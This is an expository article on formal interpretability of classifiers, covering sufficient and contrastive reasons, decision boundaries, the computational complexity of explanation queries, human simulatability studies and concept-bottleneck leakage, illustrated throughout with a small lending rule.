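# Interpretability properties of classifiers: feature effects, decision boundaries and explanations of single predictions

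## A classifier and three kinds of question about it

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank may use one to sort loan applications into approvals and rejections, and a hospital may use one to identify patients at risk of a heart attack. Most classifiers are built by machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the function to past cases, so even the people who built one may not know how it handles a given applicant or patient. The study of interpretability properties covers three kinds of question they can investigate after the classifier is fitted: how each input quantity affects the classification, where the boundaries between classes lie, and why a particular input received its class.

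*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a general definition of a classifier. A classifier reads m features, such as income or occupation. Feature j takes its values from a domain Dj, which may be ordered, like income, or unordered, like occupation. The feature space F = D1 × D2 × … × Dm is the set of all combinations of values, and the classifier is a function f from F to the set of classes. An instance is an input together with its class.

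Much of the theory covers only yes/no features and two classes, so an input is a string of zeros and ones and f(x) is 0 or 1. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, make that choice because it keeps the definitions clean and still covers several practical cases. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, note that many of their yes/no results carry over to real-valued features.

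### A lender, a score and a class

Take a lender who reads four yes/no features of each applicant: steady income (x1), a long credit history (x2), collateral (x3) and a guarantor (x4). The lender approves if

x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)).

Four yes/no features allow 16 possible applicants, and the lender approves five of them. Four of the five have income and a long history, whatever their other two features are. The fifth has income, collateral and a guarantor, but no long history.

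Many classifiers do not produce the class directly. They first compute a number, the score, and compare it with a threshold. The lender can work this way too, with three points for income, two for credit history and one each for collateral and a guarantor:

approve if 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 5.

An applicant without income gets at most four points, which is too few for approval. If the applicant has income, two more points are needed, either from the credit history or from collateral and guarantor together. The five approvals are the same as before.

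*The Explanation Game* (2025) distinguishes classifiers, which map the feature space to classes, from regression models, which map it to values. A score is a regression model inside a classifier. For example, developers usually train a two-class neural network with a final curve that squeezes the score into a number between 0 and 1. Barceló and colleagues point out that the raw score alone determines the trained network's class, so for questions about the class one can replace the curve with a step from 0 to 1.

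A feature can change the score without ever changing the class. Suppose the lender adds half a point for owning a landline telephone. Every applicant with a landline now scores higher, but no decision changes, because rejected applicants had at most four points and four and a half is still too few. The landline has no influence on the decision to lend, though someone reading the list of weights would think it had a minor one. It would affect the loan's terms if the lender also used the score to set the interest rate, so an analyst first has to settle whether a question is about the score or the class.

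### The three questions

Questions about global feature behaviour ask what a feature does across all inputs. A typical one is whether raising the feature can ever hurt. Write x[i=a] for the input x with feature i set to the value a, and let approval count as 1 and rejection as 0. The classifier is monotone in feature i if

f(x[i=a]) ≤ f(x[i=b]) for every input x and all values a ≤ b.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, motivate the condition with the example that an applicant who gets a loan without a high income should still get it with a higher income. The lender above meets the condition for all four features. If = replaces ≤ in the formula, the condition becomes that the feature is redundant, as the landline is.

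Questions about the decision boundary ask where the class changes. For yes/no features the boundary is a set of pairs of neighbouring inputs:

B = { (x, y) : x and y differ in exactly one feature, and f(x) ≠ f(y) }.

The 16 applicants form 32 such neighbouring pairs, and in 10 of them the two applicants get different decisions. Income makes the difference in five pairs, credit history in three, and collateral and guarantor in one each. When features are numbers, the boundary is instead a curve or surface, consisting of the points that have inputs of different classes arbitrarily close by. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, draw two such boundaries on a synthetic Covid-19 dataset with lung capacity and exhaled carbon monoxide as features. Logistic regression, a linear model, separates the classes with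 a straight line, and a model with a curved effect for each feature separates them with a bent one. Neural networks can produce far more irregular shapes. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) examines a network for heart-attack risk in which age and cholesterol level jointly determine the class, and approximates the boundary with formulas.

The remaining kind of question asks for an explanation of one prediction. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that lets a machine reject papers. An author might hear that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance. Or the author might hear that any paper of more than ten pages in type smaller than 11 points fails, whatever else is in it. The latter answer names a sufficient reason. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the class of input x if

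f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every input z,

where the bracket describes an input that takes its values from x for the features in S and from z for all others. An applicant with all four features has two sufficient reasons that cannot shrink any further: income with credit history, and income with collateral and guarantor. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, obtain the same pair for a four-feature circuit of their own. The advice about motivation and formulas answers the opposite question, what would have to change, and for this applicant the loss of income alone turns approval into rejection.

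### Local and global

A local statement concerns one input, and a global statement concerns every input in the domain. Bassan and colleagues convert a local query about a classifier and an input x into a global one by removing x from the query and requiring the condition to hold for every x. A globally sufficient reason is therefore a single set S of features that determines the class of every input. In the lending example, income and credit history determine the decision for the applicant who has everything, but not for an applicant with income and a short history, whose loan still depends on collateral and guarantor. Only the full set of four features is globally sufficient, since each feature has at least one boundary pair across which the decision changes.

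*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) makes a similar point about loans with a softer measure. This is the probability that a random input gets the same class as x, given that it agrees with x on the chosen features. Suppose all 16 applicants are equally likely and the chosen feature is income. For an applicant without income, the probability is 1. For an approved applicant, it is 5/8, because three of the eight applicants with income are rejected.

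Guidotti and colleagues treat locality as a spectrum between explaining a single prediction and explaining the whole model. The textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* includes questions about a group of predictions, which can be answered by treating the group as the whole dataset. According to the same chapter, people probably cannot take in a whole model at once, even a linear one with five features. They look at single weights instead, but a weight is meaningful only when the other features are held fixed. In a model of house prices, the number of rooms can have a negative weight because the model already includes floor area, and for the same floor area buyers may prefer fewer, larger rooms.

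### One function, several written forms

The lender's rule and the lender's point system are two ways of writing one function. A tree with four tests is another:

1. Steady income? If no, reject. If yes, go to 2.
2. Long credit history? If yes, approve. If no, go to 3.
3. Collateral? If no, reject. If yes, go to 4.
4. Guarantor? If yes, approve. If no, reject.

Audemard and colleagues use the same function to tell common hollyhocks from other roses by their leaves, flowers and stems. They write it in seven forms, including a list of rules, a forest of small decision trees and two neural networks. All seven give the same output for every input, so any question about the function alone has the same answer for each.

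The work needed to reach that answer can differ greatly between the tree and the point system. To count the applicants the lender approves using the tree, we add up its approving paths. One path fixes two features and leaves two free, which gives four applicants, and the other fixes all four features and gives one more, for a total of five. This method works for any tree, however many features it has. With the point system, we have to find how many combinations of 3, 2, 1 and 1 total at least 5. Barceló and colleagues prove that this counting problem is intractable for linear tests in general, under standard assumptions, though certain other questions take less computation in the linear form. Arenas and colleagues therefore separate the statement of a question, which refers only to the function, from the computation needed to answer it, which depends on how the function is represented.

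### The model families

A model family is the set of all classifiers written in one form. Three common families add up contributions from the features. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Naive Bayes estimates how frequent each feature value is within each class. For each class, it multiplies the frequencies of the observed values by the frequency of the class, as if the features were independent within a class, and picks the class with the largest product. With two classes, taking logarithms turns this into a sum with one term per feature. An additive model replaces the weights with functions of one feature each, so that the contribution of age, for example, can rise and then fall. Guidotti and colleagues include credit-risk scorecards, in which each function is constant over intervals, among additive models, and describe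 an extension that adds functions of two features at a time. If all features are yes/no, a function of one feature has only two values, so the additive model is a linear model.

Decision trees, rule lists and rule sets consist of tests. A decision tree sends each input down one path of tests to a leaf, which gives the class. A rule list applies the first if-then rule that matches the input. For example, the lending function can be written as the rule list "income and history, approve; no income, reject; collateral and guarantor, approve; otherwise reject". The rules in a rule set have no order, so several may match an input, and the model needs a way to settle conflicts, such as a majority vote. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores past cases instead of tests or weights, and gives a new input the majority class among the k stored cases most similar to it.

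A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, by simple majority in a random forest and by a weighted sum in boosted trees. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network passes the input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result or zero, whichever is larger. A final weighted sum gives the score. A logical circuit connects yes/no features to one output through AND, OR and NOT gates, and the lending rule is a circuit with three gates. A binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin.

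### How hard a question is

A classifier with four yes/no features has only 16 possible inputs, so we can answer any of these questions by listing them all. Thirty features give more than a billion inputs and a hundred give about 10^30, so we need to know whether some method avoids listing them all. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of what the algorithm receives. Here the algorithm receives a written description of the classifier and, for a local question, the input it concerns.

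The class P contains the yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than n^k, where n is the size of the input and k is fixed. One example is deciding whether a road map has a route under 100 kilometres between two towns.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku as an everyday example, because finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed puzzle takes seconds. The question "Can this applicant get the opposite decision by changing at most two features?" has the same structure, and the evidence for a "yes" is the applicant with those features changed.

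For a problem in coNP, a "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. For example, one correctly filled grid refutes the claim that a Sudoku grid has no solution, but confirming the claim may take a long search. Claims about all inputs are of this type, because one counterexample is enough to show that a classifier is not monotone in a feature, or that a set of features is not a sufficient reason.

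The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ2P, covers problems of the form "is there a choice such that, whatever else happens, a condition holds?" One example is deciding whether adding at most five clues to an unfinished Sudoku can leave it with exactly one solution. This requires finding the clues and ruling out every other way of filling the grid. Deciding whether a prediction has a sufficient reason of at most five features is much the same problem, with the fixed features as the clues.

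#P is the class of counting problems that go with NP. In how many ways can a firm give ten workers one job each, if every worker is fit for only some of the ten jobs? An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether any full assignment exists. The number of assignments is another matter. It equals the permanent, a sum of products taken from the table of who can do what, as *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025) notes, and Aaronson, in *Avi Wigderson’s “Permanent” Impact on Me*, recalls Valiant's proof of 1979 that computing the permanent is at least as hard as any combinatorial counting problem. The number of applicants a lender approves is a counting problem of this class.

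A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) states the usual belief that Σ2P goes strictly beyond NP and coNP, and that #P lies beyond Σ2P. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* still listed the question as open on 3 December 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic had each proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Claims that no polynomial-time algorithm can answer a question about a classifier therefore usually include the condition "unless P = NP". They also concern the worst case. Arenas and colleagues note that SAT solvers, programs that search for inputs satisfying a logical formula, have computed explanations for several kinds of classifier, and that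 the tree-based models in this line of work are often of moderate size.

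## What it means to be able to answer a question about a classifier

Researchers have proposed several standards for what counts as being able to answer a question about a classifier. Some concern the computation needed to find an answer, some the size of the answer, and some what a person can do with it. The same classifier can do well by one standard and badly by another, so whether people are right to call decision trees and linear models interpretable and neural networks opaque, as they often do, depends on the standard used.

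### Answers a computer can find

By the computational standard, a model family supports a query if a polynomial-time algorithm answers it for every classifier in the family. Barceló and colleagues use this idea to compare families. Take a query Q, two families C1 and C2, and two complexity classes K1 and K2, where K1 is strictly easier than K2 (P and NP, say). Then C1 is strictly more interpretable than C2 with respect to Q if

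Q for classifiers in C1 belongs to K1, and Q for classifiers in C2 is hard for K2.

Changing Q can reverse the order of two types of classifier. Deciding whether a prediction has a sufficient reason of at most k features takes polynomial time for linear classifiers but is NP-complete for decision trees. Trees have the advantage for counting, as with the lender's tree and point system, so the definition doesn't rank either type above the other overall.

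Audemard and colleagues describe each family of classifiers by which of nine queries it supports. Three produce explanations, such as one minimal sufficient reason for a prediction. The other six are checks on the classifier, such as counting the inputs in a class or finding the features in which it is monotone. Decision trees support all nine queries, while the six other families in the comparison support none, unless P = NP. This result depends on which queries are included. The list omits finding the smallest sufficient reason, which decision trees would not support.

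A language in which users can write their own queries removes the need for a fixed list. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, propose one called FOIL, for first-order interpretability logic. Its variables stand for inputs in which some features may be unknown, written ⊥. It has two basic statements. POS(x) means that x has no unknown features and the classifier puts it in the positive class. x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x wherever x is known. Users build everything else from "and", "or", "not", "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). For the lender with four features (income, credit history, collateral, guarantor), the query

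∃x ( POS(x) ∧ (⊥, 0, ⊥, ⊥) ⊆ x )

means "does the lender approve anyone without a long credit history?" The answer is yes, because of the applicant with income, collateral and a guarantor. To check that income and history together are a sufficient reason for approval, we write

∀x ( ((1, 1, ⊥, ⊥) ⊆ x ∧ FULL(x)) → POS(x) ),

where FULL(x) means that x has no unknown features. Arenas and colleagues also write a test for bias in this language: are there two applicants who differ only in protected features, such as gender or age, and get different decisions?

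It is easy to write a FOIL query that is hard to answer. One example is whether a given partial description fits some approved applicant who would stay approved if any single feature changed. For the lender the answer is always no, since losing the income turns every approval into a rejection. Arenas and colleagues prove that this query is NP-hard for decision trees in general. They also show that any fixed query can be answered for trees in polynomial time if it uses only "there is" or only "for every" over the two basic statements, and that every fixed FOIL query can be answered in polynomial time for one restricted kind of binary decision diagram. In these diagrams the features come in a fixed order, every path tests all of them, and the number of nodes per feature stays below a constant.

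The FOIL prototype answered the simpler queries quickly. It ran 60 random queries on 24 trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 features. The average time was 0.2 seconds and the longest was 2.5 seconds, on a computer with 2 gigabytes of memory. The program handles only the "there is" and "for every" queries, so these times don't show how long queries like the one on stability would take.

The computational standard works badly for parity. Suppose a classifier approves an applicant exactly when the number of "yes" features is even. A decision diagram for it needs at most two nodes per feature, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count. This makes the diagram one of the restricted kind, so every fixed FOIL query can be answered in polynomial time. But the only sufficient reason for any decision is the complete list of features. If there were thirty features, explaining a rejection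 to an applicant would require listing all thirty.

The standard also measures time relative to the size of the written classifier, which may be enormous. A decision tree for parity on thirty features has more than a billion leaves, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in that number can still be too slow to use.

### Answers that are short

In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) call a classifier interpretable if every decision has both a short sufficient reason and a short contrastive reason, which is a set of features whose values can be changed so that the class changes. A family of classifiers is interpretable if a single constant k limits the length of both reasons for every classifier in the family and every input. (A DNF, or disjunctive normal form, is a list of conditions joined by OR, each of which joins simple tests by AND.)

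The formal definition includes only sufficient reasons, because short sufficient reasons guarantee short contrastive ones. Suppose an applicant was approved, and the approval has a sufficient reason of at most k features. Copying the values of those features to a rejected applicant changes at most k features, and the result must be an approval because the copied values are sufficient for it. Short contrastive reasons don't guarantee short sufficient ones. In the parity classifier, changing any one feature flips the decision, but the sufficient reason contains every feature.

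Cooper and colleagues prove that if every decision has a sufficient reason of at most k features, then 2k^k reasons are enough to explain all decisions, however many features the classifier uses. The lender's decisions need at most three features each, so the bound is 54. Five reasons are enough to explain all of the lender's decisions, two for approvals and three for rejections.

According to Cooper and colleagues, decision trees of small fixed depth are the only commonly used family of models that meets this standard. In linear classifiers, random forests, decision lists and neural networks, the length of a reason can grow in proportion to the number of features.

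Counting the features in a sufficient reason can make a simple classifier look hard to interpret. Suppose a classifier reads 101 yes/no features and approves if at least 51 are "yes". Every sufficient reason has at least 51 features, so the classifier scores very badly on this measure, yet the rule is easy to apply by counting. The measure also ignores whether anyone can find a short reason that may exist, which Cooper and colleagues treat as a separate matter. Barceló and colleagues show that for ReLU networks, even checking whether a proposed set of features is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete.

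When features are numbers, one can measure how much of the feature space an explanation covers. *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier* (Mullins, 2019) defines an explanation of x as any ball that contains x and whose points all have the same class as x. The ball need not be centred on x. The coverage at x is the largest radius such a ball can have, or infinity if there is no limit. The classifier's guaranteed coverage is the lowest coverage at any point.

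Mullins proves that, among classifiers with at least two classes, only linear two-class classifiers have infinite coverage at every point off the boundary. For a point on one side of a flat boundary, we can enlarge the ball without limit while moving its centre away from the boundary, so that it always contains the point and never crosses. Conversely, ever larger balls with a point in common fill half the space. Each class must therefore contain a half-space next to each of its points, so there can be only two classes, with a flat boundary between them.

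This measure and the previous one can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Consider the rule "approve if income is above one threshold and savings are above another". Two features are enough to explain any of its decisions. But for an applicant who clears both thresholds by one unit, the ball has to fit into a corner, so its radius cannot exceed about 3.4 units. For applicants closer to the corner, the maximum radius shrinks towards zero. A linear classifier with a thousand weights has infinite coverage, though its sufficient reasons may contain hundreds of features. Finite coverages also depend on the units. If one analyst records income in euros and another in thousands of euros, their balls have different shapes, so Mullins allows comparisons only when the scale is fixed.

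### Answers a person can use

None of these measures involves a person. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability by whether a user can predict the outputs. Let m be the classifier, h the user's own way of reaching a conclusion, and τ a translation of inputs and classes into the user's terms. The classifier is interpretable to this user if

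τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

We compare two labels for each input. For the first, the classifier labels the input and we translate the label. For the second, we translate the input and the user labels it. If the user is a loan officer who knows the lender's rule, the two labels match for all 16 applicants. If the labels match only for some inputs, the classifier is partly interpretable to that user.

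Checking the condition directly means going through every input, and with 100 yes/no features there are about 10^30. Barbiero and colleagues mistakenly say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10^80, but their conclusion still holds. At a billion checks per second, this would take some 40 trillion years, and each check needs a person's prediction. A sample of inputs cannot replace the full check. If a classifier followed a simple rule except for one combination of thirty features, a user who knew only the rule would be wrong on about one input in a billion, and no ordinary test would reveal the exception.

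Their solution is to describe the input by a few concepts that contain everything relevant to the class. If ten yes/no concepts replace 100 pixels, the table shrinks to 1,024 rows. They prove that checking takes fewer steps than going through the full table exactly when such a compression exists and the translation preserves the meaning of the concepts. This helps with the last step, from concepts to class, but someone still has to establish that the classifier recognises each concept correctly in the raw input, which may be just as hard.

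*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) calls perfect prediction of a classifier's outputs "essential (but not enough)", because a user can match the outputs without understanding how the classifier reaches them. The paper adds three conditions. The classifier should keep only the information its task requires, its concepts should mean what the user means by them, and it should have a form the user can reason with, such as a linear one.

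### What happens when people try

Experiments can measure how well people predict a classifier's output on a limited set of inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two tasks. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of the input.

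In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used forward simulation in a preregistered experiment with 200 people. Each participant saw curves that a supposed AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Random fluctuations of similar size surrounded that stretch. A coloured highlight was meant to show which stretch mattered. It was exactly right for some participants, but for others the experimenters had shifted it so that it only partly overlapped with the true stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, everyone predicted 20 classifications without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

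| Overlap of the highlight with the true stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The highlights with 70% and 55% overlap clearly reduced accuracy, but the difference between 85% and 100% was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Participants also varied more than the averages show. With exact highlights, some predicted very well and others stayed near chance. Baer and colleagues also found people who predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, which supports the claim that prediction is not enough. The experiment used no real classifier, which gave the experimenters full control over how correct the explanation was. The result therefore concerns the highlights and cannot be used to rank model families.

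*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) comes closer to such a ranking. In the study, 340 people completed 27,600 trials with neural networks that used six features to classify wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility. Participants received the weights of a linear model approximating the network, a decision tree approximating it, or both. The weights helped most with the wines, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with the mushrooms. The tree was harder to use from memory, and finding a change that would flip the class was harder than predicting the class. So people's success with trees and linear models depends on the data and the task, much as the computational ranking depends on the query.

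In a preliminary study with 24 students, some used the weights by ignoring small contributions and estimating the rest, and some looked only at whether a weight was positive or negative. One participant reported difficulty when the total was close to zero. The weights still determine an exact answer in that case, but a person who estimates may not reach it.

Experiments of this kind are hard to run at scale, so researchers have tried using language models in place of human participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation. When they do, a high score is weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

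### Doubts about any definition

Some researchers doubt that interpretability can have a single definition. Audemard and colleagues cite Lipton's 2018 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* for the view that the term has no agreed meaning because people want different things from it in different situations. In a 2023 book quoted in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Murphy writes that there is no universal mathematical definition of interpretability and "there never will be".

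In reply, Barceló and colleagues present their notion as a formal proxy and accept that its results depend on the chosen queries. Audemard and colleagues argue that one can still formalise particular abilities, such as the ability to answer a given query quickly. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) makes the user part of the definition. One first states who has to understand the model, such as an expert, a group or another AI system, and what that user can handle. Different assumptions about the user then lead to different theories.

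This is a reasonable answer to Lipton, but it doesn't refute Murphy's claim, since none of this work offers a universal definition. Parity and majority vote also support the sceptics, because both are trivial to state but have very long sufficient reasons, so a measure that treats length as difficulty will rate them as harder than they are. The formal definitions do provide a way to settle narrower claims, such as whether trees support a particular query.

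### When a hard question is easy in practice

The computational standard in particular faces a practical objection, because a bank's actual classifier may be nothing like the worst case. Barceló and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work.

Their result on counting depends on the size of the weights. Counting a linear classifier's approvals is hard in general, but the hard cases all have weights with many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, counting is easy. We go through the features one at a time and record how many combinations reach each total. For the lender's points of 3, 2, 1 and 1, the totals from 0 to 7 occur 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 times. Approval takes at least 5 points, so the last three counts add up to the five approvals. With a hundred features worth at most ten points each, there are at most 1,001 different totals, and about 100,000 additions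 are enough.

Parameterized complexity makes this kind of observation systematic. It separates the problem size n from some quantity k that may be small in practice, such as the number of rules. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where c is a constant and f may grow quickly. The exponent of n must not depend on k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, 2^k · n is about a million steps, while n^k is 10^30.

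*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) applies this analysis to trees, rule models and their ensembles. Finding a minimal sufficient reason is intractable for large ensembles of trees, even if every tree is tiny. If there are few trees, and each has few leaves of its rarer class, finding even the smallest sufficient reason is fixed-parameter tractable. For rule lists and rule sets, having few rules also makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, but having short rules does not, even though short rules look simple.

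Small contrastive reasons are easier to find. If a classifier runs quickly on yes/no features, we can try every small set of changes. With 100 features and at most five changes, there are about 79 million sets, which a computer can handle. With up to ten changes, there are about 19 trillion. The number of sets grows roughly as n^k, where n is the number of features and k is the maximum number of changes, so this method is practical only when k is very small.

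The positive results don't guarantee fast answers, because "fixed-parameter tractable" places no practical limit on f, the part of the running time that depends on the parameters. Ordyniak and colleagues prove their result for ensembles by converting the trees into a circuit, and their bound on the circuit's complexity grows exponentially with the number of leaves of the rarer classes. Their theorems show which quantities to keep small when building a model, but one has to run a query on a particular classifier to know how long it takes.

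### Choosing a standard

Which standard to apply should depend on who produces the answer and who uses it. Suppose a regulator asks whether a higher income can ever lead to an applicant being refused a loan. A computer can produce the answer, which is a yes or a no, so only the computational standard matters, and only for that query. If the query is intractable for that family of classifiers, the analyst should still check the number of trees, the number of rules or the number of digits in the weights before giving up, because the query may be feasible when one of these is small.

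In a letter to a rejected applicant, the reason must be one that the lender can compute and the applicant can read, so the specification needs to limit the reason's length as well as the running time. Coverage is worth adding if the features are numbers on comparable scales and the applicant wants to know how widely the same reason applies.

Sometimes a person has to predict a classifier's output without a computer, as a nurse might when deciding whether to wait for a risk score. Running time and length are then not enough to show that the person can do this. The evidence has to come from testing how well the people who will do the job predict the output on the kind of inputs they will see. Testers should also ask them what rule they think the classifier follows, since some of Baer's participants predicted well while believing in the wrong rule.

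## Fixing the features and the range of inputs

Before analyzing a classifier, we have to choose which features to state the analysis in and which inputs it should cover. Both choices can change the result. Anyone can understand the four features in the lending example, but an image classifier takes pixels as input, and individual pixels are hard to interpret. The lending example also has only 16 possible applicants, so an analysis can cover all of them, though a real lender never sees some combinations of features.

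### Features a person can read

For an image classifier, a sufficient reason is a set of pixels. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) accept that such a reason is correct but question whether people can interpret it. The same difficulty arises with text when a network's inputs are fragments of words.

An interpretable representation describes the same input in terms that people understand. *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024) examines the most common type, a list of ones and zeros for one particular input. Each entry stands for a word or group of words in a text, or for a segment (a patch of neighbouring pixels) in an image. A one means the word or segment is present, and a zero means it is absent. For numbers in a table, the analyst first chooses bins. If a food contains 70 grams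 of sugar per 100 grams and one bin runs from 40 to 80, a one means "between 40 and 80" and a zero means any other amount.

The classifier cannot take this list as input, so a program has to convert it back into text, pixels or numbers. To find out how much one word matters, we set its entry to zero, convert the list and see how the score changes. For text, the program can simply delete the word. Image classifiers cannot handle missing pixels, so the program has to fill the removed segment with other pixel values. In a table, a zero for sugar could mean 10 grams or 90. The program picks a value at random, so the same list can lead to different scores.

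The result can depend on what fills a removed segment. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 84% probability, divided it into 11 segments and covered all but one of them.

| Covering of the ten segments | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Mean colour of each segment | 78% |
| A random colour for each segment | 56% |
| Black | 15% |

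The ten segments would seem to matter little if they were covered with their mean colours, but a great deal if they were covered with black. Mean colours only blur the photograph, so much of the dog remains recognisable. In a test on many photographs, they hid less information than any other covering. The gap widened as the number of segments rose from 5 to 40, because small segments are already nearly uniform in colour.

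Sokol and Flach therefore question a well-known study of a network that classified images as wolves or Eskimo dogs. The study used LIME, which fits a linear model to such lists of ones and zeros, and found that snow in the background influenced the network's choice. Replacing snow with its mean colour gives an off-white patch that still looks like snow. But this error would hide an effect of snow rather than create one, so it is a better objection to a finding that the background does not matter. Black may not be neutral either, since a network can associate dark areas with certain classes. An analyst should state what replaced the removed segments and repeat the analysis with at least one other replacement.

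The choice of bins matters too. The list for the food above does not distinguish 10 grams of sugar from 90, even if the classifier puts foods with those amounts in different classes. Sokol and Flach compared bins that each hold a quarter of the cases with bins that a decision tree chose to separate the outcomes. On four datasets, the tree's bins separated the outcomes equally well with far fewer regions. For additive models, switching between continuous numbers and bins can also change how much computation an explanation takes.

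### Classifiers with a concept layer

A network can also compute readable features itself. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network computes a number for each concept on a fixed list, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and another part computes the class from these numbers. Developers train the model on examples labelled with both the concepts and the class.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training rewards each number for predicting its concept but does not stop it from carrying other information. The missing condition is

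I(Zj ; X | Cj) = 0,

where Zj is the number for concept j, Cj is the true concept, X is the input and I is mutual information. It means that for someone who knows the true concept, the number contains no further information about the input.

They tested this on computer-generated images, with the shape of an object as the class. The concepts left out the floor colour, wall colour and orientation. A standard concept bottleneck model predicted every concept and shape correctly. When the researchers added a penalty for extra information, the concept predictions remained perfect but accuracy on shapes fell to 30%. The standard model had therefore relied on information outside its concepts. Its numbers for the concepts also reduced the uncertainty about the orientation by about a fifth, though orientation is irrelevant to shape. The penalty reduces accuracy less when the concepts are informative.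 On photographs of birds, it lowered accuracy from 78% to 74%, but some extra information remained.

If the class depends only on the concept numbers, a sufficient reason stated in those numbers holds exactly for every image. But the number for "red wing" may depend on more than whether the wing is red. If it does, correcting it by hand may change or erase other information. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase a standard model's errors.

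*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures this leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. A low leakage score can be misleading, however. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of concept model scored near zero on two other leakage measures because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the class directly from the image.

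ProtoPNet, a related type of network, learns typical image patches, or prototypes, instead of named concepts. It scores how well an image matches each prototype and computes the class from a weighted sum of the scores. Its explanation lists the best matches, but these may not be a sufficient reason for the class. Soria and colleagues illustrate this with two penguin species and five prototypes. One image scores 8 for a royal penguin's beak and at most 3 for any other prototype, so the network classifies it as a royal penguin and gives the beak as the explanation. Another image has the same score for the beak but scores 6 and 7 for two features of emperor penguins, so the network classifies it as an emperor penguin.

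In tests on trained networks, a provably sufficient list needed about 9 scores on average for handwritten digits, 41 for the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset and 239 for birds. Some of these lists may be longer than necessary, because the proofs also cover combinations of scores that no image can produce. The distances between prototypes are fixed, which rules out some combinations. When Soria and colleagues took this into account, the average for CIFAR-10 fell from 41 to 9, although this method also allowed more freedom in choosing which scores to list.

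### Which inputs count

The same effect appears in the lending example. Let D be the set of inputs that the analysis should cover. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the class of x within D if

f(y) = f(x) for every y in D that agrees with x on S.

Suppose every applicant with a guarantor (x4) also has collateral (x3), which leaves 12 of the 16 combinations. The reasons for approving the applicant with all four features then depend on whether D contains all 16 combinations or only these 12.

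| Inputs in D | Sufficient reasons that cannot shrink further |
|---|---|
| All 16 combinations | {x1, x2} and {x1, x3, x4} |
| The 12 combinations that can occur | {x1, x2} and {x1, x4} |
| This applicant and the four who differ in one feature | {x1} |

In the second row, {x1, x3, x4} shrinks to {x1, x4} because the guarantor already implies collateral. Collateral also becomes redundant, because it changed the decision for only one pair of applicants, and one of the two had a guarantor without collateral. The rule "x1 AND (x2 OR x4)" gives the same decisions for the 12 remaining applicants.

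Contrastive reasons change in the opposite direction. Suppose an applicant has income, collateral and a guarantor but no credit history. Losing the collateral alone leads to rejection, so it is a contrastive reason when D contains all 16 combinations. It is not one when D contains only the 12, because they exclude applicants with a guarantor but no collateral. A smaller D contains fewer counterexamples, so the shortest sufficient reason can only stay the same or get shorter, and the shortest contrastive reason can only stay the same, get longer or disappear. Curves that average a classifier's score have a similar problem if the average includes inputs that cannot occur.

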